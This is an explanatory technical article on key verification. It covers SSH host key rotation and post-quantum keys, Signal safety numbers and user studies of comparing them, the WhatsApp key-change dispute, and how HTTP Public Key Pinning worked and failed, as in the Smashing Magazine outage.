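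A reader commenting on *Hostkey rotation, redux* described a related attack, in which an intruder who controls a server advertises his own extra keys for a few weeks, then removes his traces. Clients that connected in those weeks would keep the keys, so he could later impersonate the server to them. Even if the administrators discovered the break-in, they would struggle to remove the planted keys from users' files, especially where the client had hashed the server names.

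The intruder could impersonate the server without rotation by stealing its existing host key, but rotation also lets him give clients a key that the administrators may not know about. A client that reconnects to the cleaned server may delete the planted key, since it is no longer on the server's list, but one that doesn't reconnect keeps it. Anyone who replaces a host key after a theft therefore needs to tell users to delete every key stored for that server, including any that the old key introduced.

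### Post-quantum keys

Many stored host keys will have to change over the next several years because of quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could break RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519, the types of host key in common use. An attacker with such a computer could work out a server's private key from the public key the server gives to every client, and then impersonate the server. A client that had stored the genuine key would accept the attacker without a warning.

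SSH developers dealt with key exchange first, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it once he has a quantum computer. OpenSSH has used post-quantum key exchange by default since April 2022. The change did not affect stored host keys, since the server still signs the exchange with the same key. GitHub enabled the method that OpenSSH now prefers, `mlkem768x25519-sha256`, on 14 October 2026, according to McDaniel's *A Quick Guide to Upgrading Your GitHub SSH Keys for Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

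Signatures seemed less urgent, since a future quantum computer cannot impersonate a server in a session that has already ended. The old signature keys only need to be retired before such a computer exists, which many observers expect in the mid-2030s. In *Plans for post-quantum-secure signature algorithms for host and public key authentication?* (July 2025), Miller wrote that there were "no concrete plans" for post-quantum signatures in OpenSSH, though he thought support fairly likely.

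The work sped up in 2026. OpenSSH added an experimental scheme in version 10.4 in July (OpenSSH, 2026) and enabled a finished form of it in version 10.6 in October (OpenSSH, 2026). Administrators who had tried the experimental version had to regenerate or remove their keys. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

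The next day, OpenSSH's developers made the new scheme the first choice for signatures in their development code. Linuxiac's *OpenSSH Adopts New Cryptographic Defaults* (2026) notes that the change had not yet reached a stable release. The developers also changed `ssh-keygen`'s default key type, but to a stronger form of ECDSA, which a quantum computer could still break. An administrator who accepts that default for a host key will have to replace the key again.

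The new scheme combines a post-quantum method, ML-DSA, with Ed25519. A signature is valid only if both parts are, so an attacker would have to break both methods to forge one. *Post-Quantum Composite Signatures in SSH* (Miller, 2026) forbids reusing an existing Ed25519 key as one of the parts, so every server that adopts the scheme needs a new host key. The public key is also longer, at 1,344 bytes compared with 32 for Ed25519 alone. For Ylonen's company with 100,000 servers, a complete list of keys would grow from about 3 megabytes to about 134.

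If administrators simply replace old keys with new ones, users will see so many false alarms that they could easily miss a real attack. Miller expects key rotation to help avoid this. A server can introduce its post-quantum key in a session secured by the old key, then retire the old key once its clients have learned the new one. This has to happen before attackers can forge the old key's signatures, since they could then introduce false replacement keys. A client that has not connected by then will need to get the new key some other way.

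## Signal: comparing safety numbers with the other person

To check a changed SSH key, a user has to find an administrator who knows the right fingerprint, and Gutmann's support staff could not recall anyone trying. Checking is easier in Signal because the person who can confirm the key is the one the user is already messaging. The app gives each pair of users a 60-digit safety number. If both phones show the same number, nobody has substituted a false key.

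### Where a contact's key comes from

When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone gets his key from Signal's server. Schröder, Huber and colleagues, in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), describe the steps:

1. Bob installs Signal and confirms his phone number with a code that arrives by text message or voice call.
2. His phone generates a long-term identity key pair and a supply of short-lived keys, called prekeys. It signs one prekey with the identity key and uploads the public halves to the server.
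3. Alice's phone asks the server for Bob's identity key and two of his prekeys.
4. Her phone derives a shared secret from them and stores Bob's identity key.

The prekeys let Alice write to Bob while his phone is switched off. They change often, but the identity key normally stays the same until Bob reinstalls the app or changes phones, so it is the key worth checking.

Signal combines an intermediary with trust on first use. Alice relies on the server for Bob's key at first contact, and her phone then checks that the key stays the same. Neal (2021), writing for the rival encryption project Sequoia PGP, compares this to relying on a single certificate authority that also carries the messages. Whoever controls Signal's server is already on the path between Alice and Bob, while an attacker with a false web certificate still has to get onto the victim's network path.

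As with SSH, nothing warns Alice if the first key she receives is false. She has to compare keys with Bob to find out.

### How Signal builds the number

The safety number consists of two fingerprints, one for each person. Vincent Breitmoser summarised the formula in a mailing-list message that Joe (2017), in *Question regarding Whatsapp/Signal Safety Numbers*, quotes. For Bob, it works like this:

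1. The app joins Bob's public identity key to his user ID.
2. It runs the result through the hash function SHA-512 5,200 times.
3. It converts the output into 30 decimal digits.

The app does the same for Alice, sorts the two fingerprints and joins them. The code of Signal's desktop app (Signal, 2020) uses 5,200 rounds and takes only the two users' account IDs and identity keys as inputs. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, who designed the sorting, describes it in *Safety number updates*, posting as moxie0 (2016). Without the sorting, each phone might put its owner's digits first, and the two screens would differ. If Alice's fingerprint starts with 04271 and Bob's with 83160, both phones show hers first.

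The repeated hashing adds almost no delay for an ordinary user, but an attacker has to do it for every false key he tries. There are 10³⁰ possible fingerprints, or about 2¹⁰⁰, so he would need about 10³⁰ attempts to match Bob's.

Breitmoser suggested hashing everything into one 30-digit number, which would halve the comparison work. Perrin (2017), who helped design Signal's protocol, replied that this would make the number easier to attack. Mallory, the attacker in the middle, could generate one list of false keys for Alice and another for Bob, then look for a pair that made both phones show the same number. With 2⁵⁰ keys on each list, she would have 2¹⁰⁰ pairs, enough to expect a match. A joint number would need about 60 digits to be as strong as the current one, and users could no longer separate one person's fingerprint from the other's.

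Earlier versions of Signal displayed the two fingerprints separately, in hexadecimal. Between them, Alice and Bob had four strings and two QR codes, and moxie0 reports that people often couldn't tell which ones to compare. He chose decimal digits for the safety number because every language the app supports has a way to write them.

### Comparing by camera or aloud

If Alice and Bob are together, one scans the QR code on the other's screen and the app compares the numbers. If they are apart, they can read the digits out over the phone or send them through another service. They should not use the Signal chat, since that is the channel they are checking. If the numbers match, Alice can tap "Mark as verified", which puts a checkmark beside Bob's name on her phone only.

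Reading 60 digits aloud is tedious. Joe overheard a group of friends trying Signal for the first time and deciding to read out only some of them. How much this matters depends on which digits they skip. Alice's phone already has her own genuine key, so only the six groups of five digits in Bob's half can expose a false key for him. Suppose Mallory knows in advance which of those groups Alice will compare:

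| Groups compared in Bob's half | Hashes Mallory needs | Time at a trillion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁸ | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 3 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | About two months |
| 5 | 5 × 10²⁸ | About 1.6 billion years |
| 6 | 5 × 10³³ | About 160 trillion years |

Friends who compare only the first and last groups of the full safety number check just one group from each person's half, which gives almost no protection against a prepared attacker. Picking groups at random during the call is safer. If Mallory had spent two months matching three of Bob's six groups, checking one random group from his half would still have a 50% chance of exposing her.

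People also miss differences when they do look at every digit. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023), 162 participants compared numbers made up of four, eight or twelve groups of digits. Each participant saw 20 pairs, of which twelve were identical, four were unrelated and four differed in only one group. The researchers placed that group just after the midpoint, where earlier work suggested people pay least attention. Participants wrongly accepted mismatched numbers significantly more often when the numbers were longer, but rarely rejected identical ones at any length.

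Turner and colleagues conclude that the full number gives considerably less security than people usually assume. That is fair compared with a perfect reader, but Mallory would still need over a billion years, at the rate in the table, to find a false key that matches five of Bob's six groups. The more practical danger is that people skip groups. Participants in the study compared numbers alone on a screen, so it provides little evidence about two friends reading to each other and none about QR codes.

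### When the number changes

A contact's safety number usually changes because they have a new phone or have reinstalled the app, although Signal notes on its help page that neither always changes it. Before late 2016, Signal blocked all messages between two people after a change until the user approved the new key. Many users told the developers they wanted to know about changes without having their messages blocked. Signal then introduced an advisory mode, which puts a notice in the chat and lets messages continue.

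If Alice hasn't marked Bob as verified, she gets the notice and can keep writing. If she has, the checkmark disappears and the app won't send her next message until she approves the change. For unverified contacts, Signal therefore accepts a changed key by default, whereas OpenSSH refuses it.

Signal users can approve a changed safety number without comparing it with the other person. In *Something isn’t secure, but I’m not sure how that translates*, Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019) examined every warning in the version of Signal then in use. When the app blocked a message, the user could clear the warning by tapping "Send", marking the contact as verified again, or closing a banner. Blocking the message made the warning hard to miss, but a user in a hurry could dismiss it as quickly as an SSH user types "yes".

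### The dispute over WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages with Signal's protocol but handles changed keys differently, which caused a public argument in 2017. On 13 January that year, the Guardian reported a "backdoor" that the cryptography researcher Tobias Boelter had found, according to IBTimes UK's *WhatsApp slams accusation its encryption has a 'backdoor' for government snooping*. Security Affairs reports that he had told the company about it in April 2016.

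The problem affected messages that had not yet reached the recipient. Suppose Alice writes to Bob while his phone is off, and someone who controls WhatsApp's server holds back her messages and announces a new key for Bob. Alice's phone re-encrypts the messages with the new key and resends them. It notifies her of the change only if she has turned on security notifications, which are off by default, and only after it has resent the messages. Signal at that time would have left the messages unsent until she approved the new key.

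Marlinspike replied in Signal's *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* that every encrypted messenger has to deal with changed keys. WhatsApp would not re-encrypt a message after showing the double check mark for delivery, so an attacker could not use re-encryption to recover old conversations. He thought the only reasonable question was whether the notices should block messages.

A critical article archived by News Sniffer argued that anyone who had turned on the notifications had asked for the best available privacy and would accept an interruption. Defenders said that cautious users could change the default. Boing Boing (2017) reported the critics' reply that most people never do, and that being in danger does not give someone the technical knowledge to see why they should.

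The main argument against blocking everyone is that it would annoy people into leaving. Schröder and colleagues suggested in 2016 that WhatsApp hid its warnings by default for this reason, since confused users might get angry and uninstall the app, but their study did not measure this. Arcieri added in *Key rotation, user experience, and crypto reporting* that most key changes are innocent, so users who have to approve each one will almost always do so. If he is right, blocking would interrupt users often and stop few attacks. Someone who left WhatsApp for ordinary text messages would also lose encryption altogether.

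Marlinspike also argued against blocking messages only for people who had turned on notifications. Zeus News quotes him as saying that this would reveal to the server whom it could attack unnoticed. After ordinary reinstallations, the server could identify people with notifications off because their phones would have re-sent messages at once. When every phone re-sends, the server can't tell who will see a notice.

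This is a good argument against blocking some users and not others, but it does not apply to blocking everyone, as Signal had done. Without blocking, even a cautious user who has turned on notifications may expose several sensitive messages before she learns that anything is wrong, and her ability to notice mainly helps by deterring attacks on others. For an app with over a billion users, few of whom compare keys, the non-blocking default still seems reasonable, for much the same reason that SSH's designers allowed unchecked first connections.

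### Can people catch an attacker?

Schröder and colleagues tested this by attacking chats in a laboratory. Their 28 participants, all computer science students at the University of Vienna, exchanged messages with "Bob", played by a researcher. Partway through, the team substituted a false key, as a compromised server could. Messages stopped going through, and the app reported that Bob had a new identity.

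Every participant noticed the error, but 21 of the 28 failed to compare the keys correctly. Eight never reached the page that displayed them, and four accepted the new key without reading the message. Thirteen wrongly believed they had verified Bob. Six of these thought they had verified him by accepting his new key, and four had met him or asked him questions, which cannot detect an attacker who relays the answers.

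Even among the seven who compared the keys properly, some did not understand the result. Three suspected some kind of attack, and three thought the app was malfunctioning. One participant said, "Well great, and now what?"

The students had more help than real users get. In a pilot with six people, nobody compared keys, so the researchers told the main group to verify Bob and mentioned that they could call him into the room. But the students also used an old version of Signal that showed two hexadecimal keys and gave no instructions, so their failure rate does not apply to the current app.

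### Finding and finishing the check

In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) studied WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger, which have checks similar to Signal's. They recruited 36 pairs of people who knew each other and asked one person in each pair to send the other a credit card number. They told twelve of the pairs only to make sure that they were talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages. These pairs completed the check in 14% of attempts. Most relied on recognising a voice or face, or asked questions only the friend could answer.

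The other 24 pairs first read six short slides explaining that each person has a key and that the two should compare what they see. Their overall success rate was 79%. It was highest, at 96%, on Viber, which starts a call and displays the key during it. It was 79% on WhatsApp and 63% on Messenger.

These figures overstate success on WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers counted seven WhatsApp pairs and ten Messenger pairs as successful even though they sent the key as text through the app they were checking, where a real attacker could have altered it.

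The check was also slow. Successful pairs took an average of 3.2 minutes to find it and, according to the researchers, another 7.8 minutes to complete it, or about 11 minutes in total. A chart in the paper suggests that the 7.8 minutes may include the search, but even that is far too long for most conversations.

The same group then modified Signal. *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 30 pairs used either the ordinary app or a version with prompts and a simpler check. They received no training, only a small bonus for secure behaviour. The new version raised the success rate from 30% to 90% and reduced the time needed to find the check and make the comparison. Many participants still did not know what the check was for.

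### Explaining the risk

Wu and colleagues questioned whether getting everyone to compare keys was the right aim. The check takes time and needs both people to be available at once, and many conversations contain nothing worth intercepting. They wanted users to understand the risk well enough to decide for themselves whether to compare keys.

The researchers began with 45 pairs of participants, mostly students, who used the existing Signal app to arrange lunch and then share holiday photos. Between the two tasks, the researchers simulated an attack, and each group of 15 pairs saw a different warning. When the app failed to deliver a message or blocked it, about half the participants felt there was a risk (13 of 30 in one group and 16 of 30 in the other). When it only added a line to the chat, 4 of 30 did. This supports one point made by WhatsApp's critics, that people easily overlook a notice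 that doesn't interrupt them.

Only five of the 45 pairs of participants compared their safety numbers. Some participants thought the notice of a changed number meant that Signal had improved their security. Eleven flipped the switch that marks a contact as verified, but none of them understood what it did.

The redesign called the comparison a "privacy check", told users in advance that they would need to meet or talk by phone, and let them choose "Not now". It also explained what a match or mismatch meant. Of 15 new pairs, six completed the check and three did part of it. Of those questioned, 50% correctly explained its purpose, up from 16%.

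The numbers are small. Every pair in the second test saw an interrupting warning, but a third of the original pairs did not, so the interruption as well as the explanation may have contributed to the better result. The redesign also introduced a new error. In the three pairs that did only part of the check, one person tapped "Match" without comparing anything, and the app showed a message congratulating them on their privacy.

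Several participants understood the warning but declined to check because the photos were not sensitive or the timing was bad. A study that counts only completed checks would record them as failures, even though skipping the check was sensible for holiday photos.

### Letting software do the comparison

Better prompts help people find and understand the check, but the other person still has to be available to do it. Innovations Report's *On the difficulties of performing authentication ceremonies* describes a security researcher, Fassl, who spent several months trying to verify all his contacts. He found planning and organisation the hardest part, including how to bring up the subject in conversation.

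One way around this is to publish keys on social media. *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!* (Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues, 2019) describes a modified Signal designed to post each user's key to her social media accounts and automatically compare it with the key from Signal's server. Alice only had to confirm that the profiles on her screen were Bob's. The researchers tested a simulated version with 42 people in a laboratory and surveyed another 421 online. Participants found it fast and convenient, and liked that the other person did not need to be present. But many distrusted social media companies and did not see how a public profile could make a chat more private.

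That study did not include an attack, so it could not show whether participants would fall for a fake profile. *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method under attack. Participants played whistleblowers in an authoritarian state who had to contact journalists. A journalist could log in to an outside account, and the company running it would sign a statement linking that account to the chat's safety number. The participant then decided whether the account belonged to the journalist.

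In a pilot, the government in the story caught three of nine participants because of the new method. After the researchers improved the screens, it caught one of 18 that way, but another six missed an attack for other reasons. Over a third therefore failed, even though the story gave them a strong reason to be careful. The method also relies on the account provider, so it replaces part of the direct check with another intermediary.

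*Automating Key Fingerprint Comparisons in Secure Mobile Messaging Apps* (Alatawi and Saxena, 2024) describes software that compares safety numbers using only the two people's phones. Bob's phone sends the safety number by text message and reads it out during a call, and Alice's phone compares both copies with its own. The software made no errors in the paper's tests. It removes the risk of misreading digits, but someone who had taken over Bob's phone number might control both the texts and the calls.

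### What a matching number does not prove

On its help page, Signal warns that a safety number "does not verify anyone's identity", but it also tells users that if the numbers are identical, they can be sure they are communicating with the right person. The warning is more accurate. A match shows that Alice's phone has the identity key that Bob's account uses. Someone who picks up Bob's unlocked phone has the same key. And if Alice has never met Bob, an impostor can use their own Signal account and read her a number that matches.

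An attacker can also take over an account, and whether the safety number changes depends on how he does it. If he registers Bob's phone number on a new phone, that phone normally generates a new identity key. Bob's contacts then see a changed safety number, and those who had verified Bob must approve the new one before sending a message.

Bob can link a computer to his Signal account by scanning a QR code on its screen with his phone. SandboxAQ's *Protecting Signal Keys on Desktop* lists identity keys as belonging to the user and prekeys as belonging to each device. Signal's code for the safety number uses the identity key and account ID but nothing about the device, so linking a computer should leave the number unchanged.

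An attacker can exploit this by sending Bob a QR code that links the attacker's computer to Bob's account and telling him it is for something else. If Bob scans it, the computer receives his new messages, correctly encrypted for his account. Alice's checkmark stays in place, and if she and Bob compare safety numbers again, the numbers will match.

Russian attackers known as UNC5792 have targeted Signal accounts through linked devices and recovery keys, without attacking the encryption, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says*. The automatic key verification that Signal introduced in August 2026 does not establish who controls an account. Alice cannot see the app's list of devices linked to Bob's account, so she has to ask him to check it for an unfamiliar computer.

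## HTTP Public Key Pinning: how a site told browsers which keys to accept

With SSH and Signal, the user has to work out what a changed key means. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) moved that work to the website's operator, who listed in advance the keys that visitors' browsers should accept. If a returning visitor's browser found none of those keys in the site's certificate chain, it refused to connect, and the visitor could not override the refusal. HPKP grew out of a simpler scheme that Google had built into Chrome for its own sites.

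### Pins built into Chrome

Chrome came with pins for most Google sites from version 13 in 2011. ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a blog post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, lists the permitted authorities as Verisign, Equifax, GeoTrust and Google's own intermediate. If any other authority issued a certificate for a pinned Google site, Chrome rejected it, even if it trusted that authority's root for other sites.

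In August 2011, the pins caught an attack in which someone used a false certificate from the Dutch authority DigiNotar to intercept traffic to Google, mainly from users in Iran. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) reported that Chrome had detected the certificate and protected its users. Palmer (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, credits pinning with uncovering the incident, after an affected user posted a screenshot of Chrome rejecting the certificate. Browsers without pins accepted it because they trusted DigiNotar.

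On 24 December 2012, Chrome blocked another unauthorised certificate for Google's sites. Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013) traces it to TURKTRUST, a Turkish authority. In August 2011, TURKTRUST had mistakenly given two organisations intermediate certificates, which let their holders issue certificates for any website, instead of ordinary ones. Nobody noticed the mistake for 16 months. Google's post does not say how Chrome recognised the certificate, but Kranch and Bonneau's *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air* credits Chrome's pins with uncovering most of the authority failures known since 2011. It adds that many earlier failures may have gone undetected.

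A site's operator had to email the Chrome team to get on this list, and Palmer, an engineer on that team, admitted that this did not scale. In November 2014, Kranch and Bonneau found pins for 271 base domains (names such as example.com, without subdomains), 262 of which belonged to Google. The list still included Lavabit, an email service that had suspended operations in August 2013.

Upkeep was the harder problem, because if a site changed to an unpinned key, its visitors couldn't connect until Google updated the browser. Langley (2011), in the same mailing-list discussion as Palmer, called built-in pinning a "crappy, dangerous solution" that was possible only because Chrome updated so quickly. If 100,000 sites had joined and each had changed its pins every two years, Google would have had to process about 137 changes a day, and any mistake could have cut off a site's visitors.

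The list was still worth keeping for a small number of sites. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, later arranged to update it separately from the browser so that Google could fix broken pins faster. Chrome 106 began enforcing the pins on Android by default, according to Google (2023). The list outlived HPKP, which Google had planned to remove from Chrome in 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *Google to Remove Support for PKP in Chrome*.

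### What the header contained

In September 2011, a week after the discussion of DigiNotar, Palmer (2011), in *Certificate Pinning via HSTS*, proposed letting sites announce their own pins. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published a developed version as RFC 7469 in April 2015. Under this standard, a site sent its pins in an HTTP header, a line of instructions that accompanies a web page and that visitors normally never see. A header might look like this, with the pins shortened:

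```
Public-Key-Pins: pin-sha256="E9CZ...U1g="; pin-sha256="LPJN...mCQ=";
    max-age=2592000; includeSubDomains;
    report-uri="https://reports.example.net/pins"
```

Each pin is the SHA-256 hash of a public key together with the key's type and parameters. According to ImperialViolet, if the hash left these out, an attacker might get a browser to interpret the key as a different kind of key.

The designers chose to hash keys instead of certificates because authorities often reissue a certificate with the same key, which changes the certificate's hash but not the key's. This mattered in March 2016, when the authority Let's Encrypt began issuing from a new intermediate certificate. Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* notes that the new certificate used the old one's key, so sites that had pinned that key stayed reachable.

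The `max-age` value sets how long, in seconds, the browser should remember the pins, here 30 days. Each visit restarts this period, so if Alice visits on 1 March and again on 20 March, her browser keeps the pins until 19 April. A long period protects people who visit rarely, but it also prolongs the damage if the pins are wrong. Evans and colleagues suggested that browsers limit the period to about 60 days.

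With `includeSubDomains`, the pins for example.com also cover subdomains such as mail.example.com. This can block access to a subdomain that uses different keys and sends its own pins. Evans and colleagues give an example in which a browser can reach the subdomain if it goes there first, but not if it has already visited the main site.

Leaving subdomains out can be dangerous too. Kranch and Bonneau found that the built-in pins for Twitter and Facebook did not cover all their subdomains, but browsers would send the sites' login cookies to any subdomain. An attacker with a false certificate for an unpinned subdomain could have collected a user's cookie and logged in as that user without failing a pin check.

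When a connection failed the test, the browser sent a report to the `report-uri` address with the certificate chain it had received and the pins it had checked it against. A site could also send its pins in a separate header, `Public-Key-Pins-Report-Only`. The browser then reported failures but still connected, and it did not store the pins after the visit. This let an operator test a configuration without risk to visitors, but gave them no protection. Evans and colleagues advised operators to start with this mode, then enforce the pins for minutes or hours before moving to longer periods.

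### How the browser tested a connection

Suppose Alice visits example.com for the first time. The site's certificate chain contains its own key a, an intermediate authority's key b and a root key c.

1. Her browser validates the chain in the usual way.
2. The site sends a header with two pins, one for b and one for a reserve key, z.
3. The browser checks that at least one pin matches a key in the chain and at least one does not. It then stores the pins and their expiry date under the site's name.
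4. On her next visit, the browser validates the chain again, hashes every key in it and compares the results with the stored pins.
5. If any of them match, the connection continues, and a new valid header replaces the stored pins.

The connection passes if at least one hash from the validated certificate chain matches a stored pin.

The browser accepts the genuine site because its chain, {a, b, c}, shares b with the stored pins, {b, z}. If an attacker obtains a false certificate from an unrelated authority, his chain might be {m, n, r}, which shares nothing with the pins, so the browser refuses it. But if he deceives the intermediate authority that the site itself uses, his chain is {m, b, c}, which also contains b, so the browser accepts it.

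The browser ignores any certificates the server sends that are not needed to validate the chain. Otherwise an attacker could pass the pin check by attaching a copy of the genuine intermediate certificate, which is public.

Kranch and Bonneau point out that a browser without specific pins in effect pins every site to the full list of trusted roots. HPKP let a site replace that set of several hundred keys with a set of two or three.

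### Why HPKP was trust on first use

Unlike the pins built into Chrome, the pins in a site's header could not protect a user's first visit, so Evans and colleagues describe HPKP as a trust-on-first-use mechanism. An attacker who intercepted that visit using a fraudulent certificate that the browser accepted could send their own pins, causing the browser to reject the real site later.

He can also omit the header, which is harder to discover. A false SSH host key would later conflict with the real server's key, but here the browser stores nothing that could conflict with the real site, so Alice's next visit looks like any other first visit.

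Pins also expire, while an SSH client keeps a host key until someone removes it. If a site sets a `max-age` of 30 days and Alice visits every six weeks, every visit is a first contact and the pins never protect her.

### Why a policy needed a backup pin

One pin had to match the site's current certificate chain, which kept the site from immediately locking out its visitors by pinning only keys it was not using. The site also had to pin a reserve key outside the chain, which was meant to prevent a lockout if the operator later lost the main key. She could then install the reserve key, and returning browsers would already have a pin for it.

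Unlike OpenSSH's key rotation, HPKP did not require a server to prove that it held the backup key, so the operator could keep the private half offline. A malicious site could not gain anything by pinning another site's key, because the browser still required a certificate with the right name.

However, the browser could not tell whether a backup key existed. It counted any correctly formed hash outside the certificate chain as a backup. Evans and colleagues warned that "an untested backup is no backup at all" and advised operators to rehearse the switch, and to get a certificate for the backup key in advance from a different authority.

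### The exception for locally installed roots

Chrome did not enforce pins when the chain ended in a root certificate that someone had added to the computer, and the standard allowed other browsers to make the same exception. Many companies inspect their employees' web traffic through a proxy, which presents its own certificate for each site. Some antivirus programs, parental controls and debugging tools do the same. ImperialViolet explains that Chrome had to keep working in these situations.

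The exception does little harm if the person who added the root already controls the computer, since that person could usually replace the browser too. But it also helps anyone else who obtains the root's private key. Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning* describes how Dell and Lenovo shipped computers with added roots and the matching private keys. An attacker who extracted such a key could forge a certificate for any website, and the site's pins would not protect the owners of those computers.

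### Which key to pin

A site could pin any key in its chain. A key near the root left more authorities able to issue an acceptable certificate, while the site's own key made the site easier to break:

| Pinned key | False certificates that still pass | What can lock visitors out |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own | Only one for a stolen pinned key | Losing both the main key and the backup |
| An intermediate authority's | Any issued through that intermediate | The authority switches to another intermediate key |
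| A root authority's | Any issued under that root | The site changes authority, or the browser builds a chain to another root |

In March 2016, Netcraft found that the image library Pixabay was telling browsers to pin two keys for a year, its own key and a backup it also held. An attacker could not get around those pins by tricking a certificate authority, but if Pixabay had lost both keys, returning visitors might have been shut out for months.

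Mozilla pinned two keys for its support site for 15 days. Both belonged to the certificate authority DigiCert, so only DigiCert could issue an acceptable certificate, but Mozilla depended on DigiCert staying in business.

GitHub pinned one root key from DigiCert and another from Symantec, so it could switch certificate authorities if one failed. However, it set `max-age` to 300 seconds. Netcraft called this policy practically toothless because an attacker only had to wait five minutes after a user's last visit.

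Most sites that used pinning pinned the key of an intermediate certificate authority. A Blogthinkbig study of the million most popular sites put the share at 73.65%. One reason was that the standard Let's Encrypt software generated a new key at every renewal, so a pin for the site's own key would soon have stopped matching.

Pinning an intermediate seems a sensible compromise for an ordinary site, because it excludes nearly every authority in the browser's list without making the site depend on a single file. But the site must still trust the authority it has chosen. More than 6% of the servers in Netcraft's survey pinned the same intermediate from Comodo, which attackers had already broken into.

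Ristic (2016), in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?*, favoured pinning two or three authorities but thought few operators understood certificates well enough to choose the right keys. Roots can be particularly confusing. ImperialViolet gives the example of GoDaddy's root, which another authority, Valicert, had also signed to support older browsers. Newer browsers stopped at GoDaddy's root before reaching Valicert's, so a site that pinned only Valicert's key would have failed in them.

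### How many sites used it, and how many got it wrong

Very few sites adopted HPKP. In November 2014, before the standard was final, Kranch and Bonneau found that 18 of the million most popular sites were trying to set pins, and 12 of them did so securely. Netcraft's March 2016 survey found the header in use with 0.09% of certificates, fewer than 4,100 in all.

In August 2016, Helme (2016) crawled the top million sites again and found 375 using the header, according to Ristic, plus 76 in report-only mode. About 30,000 used HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a simpler header that makes browsers always use encryption. Helme (2017), in *Alexa Top 1 Million Analysis*, counted 501 sites with enforced pins.

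In the largest of these scans, in April 2017, Amann, Gasser and colleagues received the header from 6,181 of 28 million domains, or 0.02% (*Mission Accomplished?*).

Netcraft found that about a third of these headers were misconfigured and did nothing, which left fewer than 3,000 certificates with working pins. A quarter of the servers gave only one pin and therefore had no backup. The Samba project's mailing-list site gave two, but both keys were in its current certificate chain, so it had no backup either. Other operators mistyped the name of the hash function, in one case as "SHA245". ProPublica, a news organisation, left out the quotation marks around the pins on its site for confidential tips, but later fixed the error.

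The standard required browsers to ignore a header that broke its rules. The site then loaded just as it would have with working pins, and only the browser's developer tools showed the error. To find the error by visiting the site, an operator would have needed to present a valid certificate chain containing none of the pinned keys and see whether the browser refused it.

Ignoring faulty headers was the safer way to keep sites reachable, because enforcing a mistyped pin could have locked visitors out for weeks. The browser still validated certificates in the usual way, but the operator believed the site had protection it lacked.

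Failure reports could also go undelivered. Netcraft found a site that told browsers to send them to the same address it had pinned, so if the pins failed there, the browser could not deliver the report either.

Amann and colleagues found at least one valid pin on 86% of the domains that sent the header. A policy with one valid pin may still lack a backup, so this does not show that operators had become more careful since Netcraft's survey. Some of the invalid pins were examples copied from the standard, and others were placeholder text such as "base64+backup==".

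Browsers ignored the placeholders because they were not proper hashes. A correctly formed example would have been more dangerous, because an operator could have pinned her real key and copied the example as her backup pin. Browsers would have accepted the policy, although she had no backup key to install in an emergency.

Kranch and Bonneau found that five of the nine non-Google base domains in Chrome's built-in pin list loaded scripts or similar content from addresses without pins. An attacker with a false certificate for one of those addresses could have replaced a script and taken control of the page, even though the page itself came over a pinned connection.

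Low adoption had causes other than ignorance. Internet Explorer, Edge and Safari did not support the header in March 2016, and Netcraft argued that small sites had little reason to take the risk, because false certificates were rare and attackers were more likely to use them against the largest sites. Many operators who used pins kept them short-lived. Among domains that sent both headers, Amann and colleagues found that a third set HPKP's `max-age` to ten minutes.

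## Why browsers removed HTTP Public Key Pinning

HPKP's designers expected operators to lose keys, so they required every site to pin a backup. In October 2016, Smashing Magazine, a website for web designers, had two backup pins but still locked out most of its readers for four days. A year later, two of the three people who wrote the standard were working to remove it from Chrome.

### The Smashing Magazine outage

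The trouble began when the magazine renewed an expiring certificate. Biilmann, in *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*, reproduces the headers it sent before and after the change. With the pins shortened, they were:

```
Before:  pin-sha256="8RoC..."; pin-sha256="78j8..."; pin-sha256="GQGO...";
         max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains

After:   pin-sha256="35L+..."; pin-sha256="78j8..."; pin-sha256="GQGO...";
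         max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains
```

The magazine generated a new key, replaced the old key's hash with the new one in the header, and installed the new certificate at the same time. The new header lists the key in use and two others, so it looks correct on its own, but returning visitors' browsers were still applying the old header, which they had been told to remember for 31,536,000 seconds (365 days). The old header pinned 8RoC, 78j8 and GQGO, and the new certificate's chain contained none of those keys.

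A browser checks pins before it loads a page, so these visitors never received the corrected header. Browsers would also have rejected the magazine's old certificate because it had expired. The magazine needed an unexpired certificate that used a key these visitors' browsers had pinned.

Biilmann, a co-founder of the hosting company Netlify, helped the magazine get one. Biilmann, in *How To Issue A New SSL Certificate With An Old SSL Key*, describes the recovery:

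1. The magazine's web host found the old private key on the web server. It had first said that its copy needed a password, which the magazine did not know.
2. The magazine added the old key to the new header, making four pins, and cut `max-age` to one day.
3. It waited a few hours, so that people who had stored only the new header's pins could return and pick up the old key's pin as well.
4. It obtained a new certificate for the old key and installed it.

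The third step was necessary because the outage had created two groups of visitors who needed different keys:

| When the browser last stored pins | Stored pins | Certificate on the new key, 35L+ | Certificate on the old key, 8RoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the renewal | 8RoC, 78j8, GQGO | Refused | Accepted |
| During the outage | 35L+, 78j8, GQGO | Accepted | Refused |
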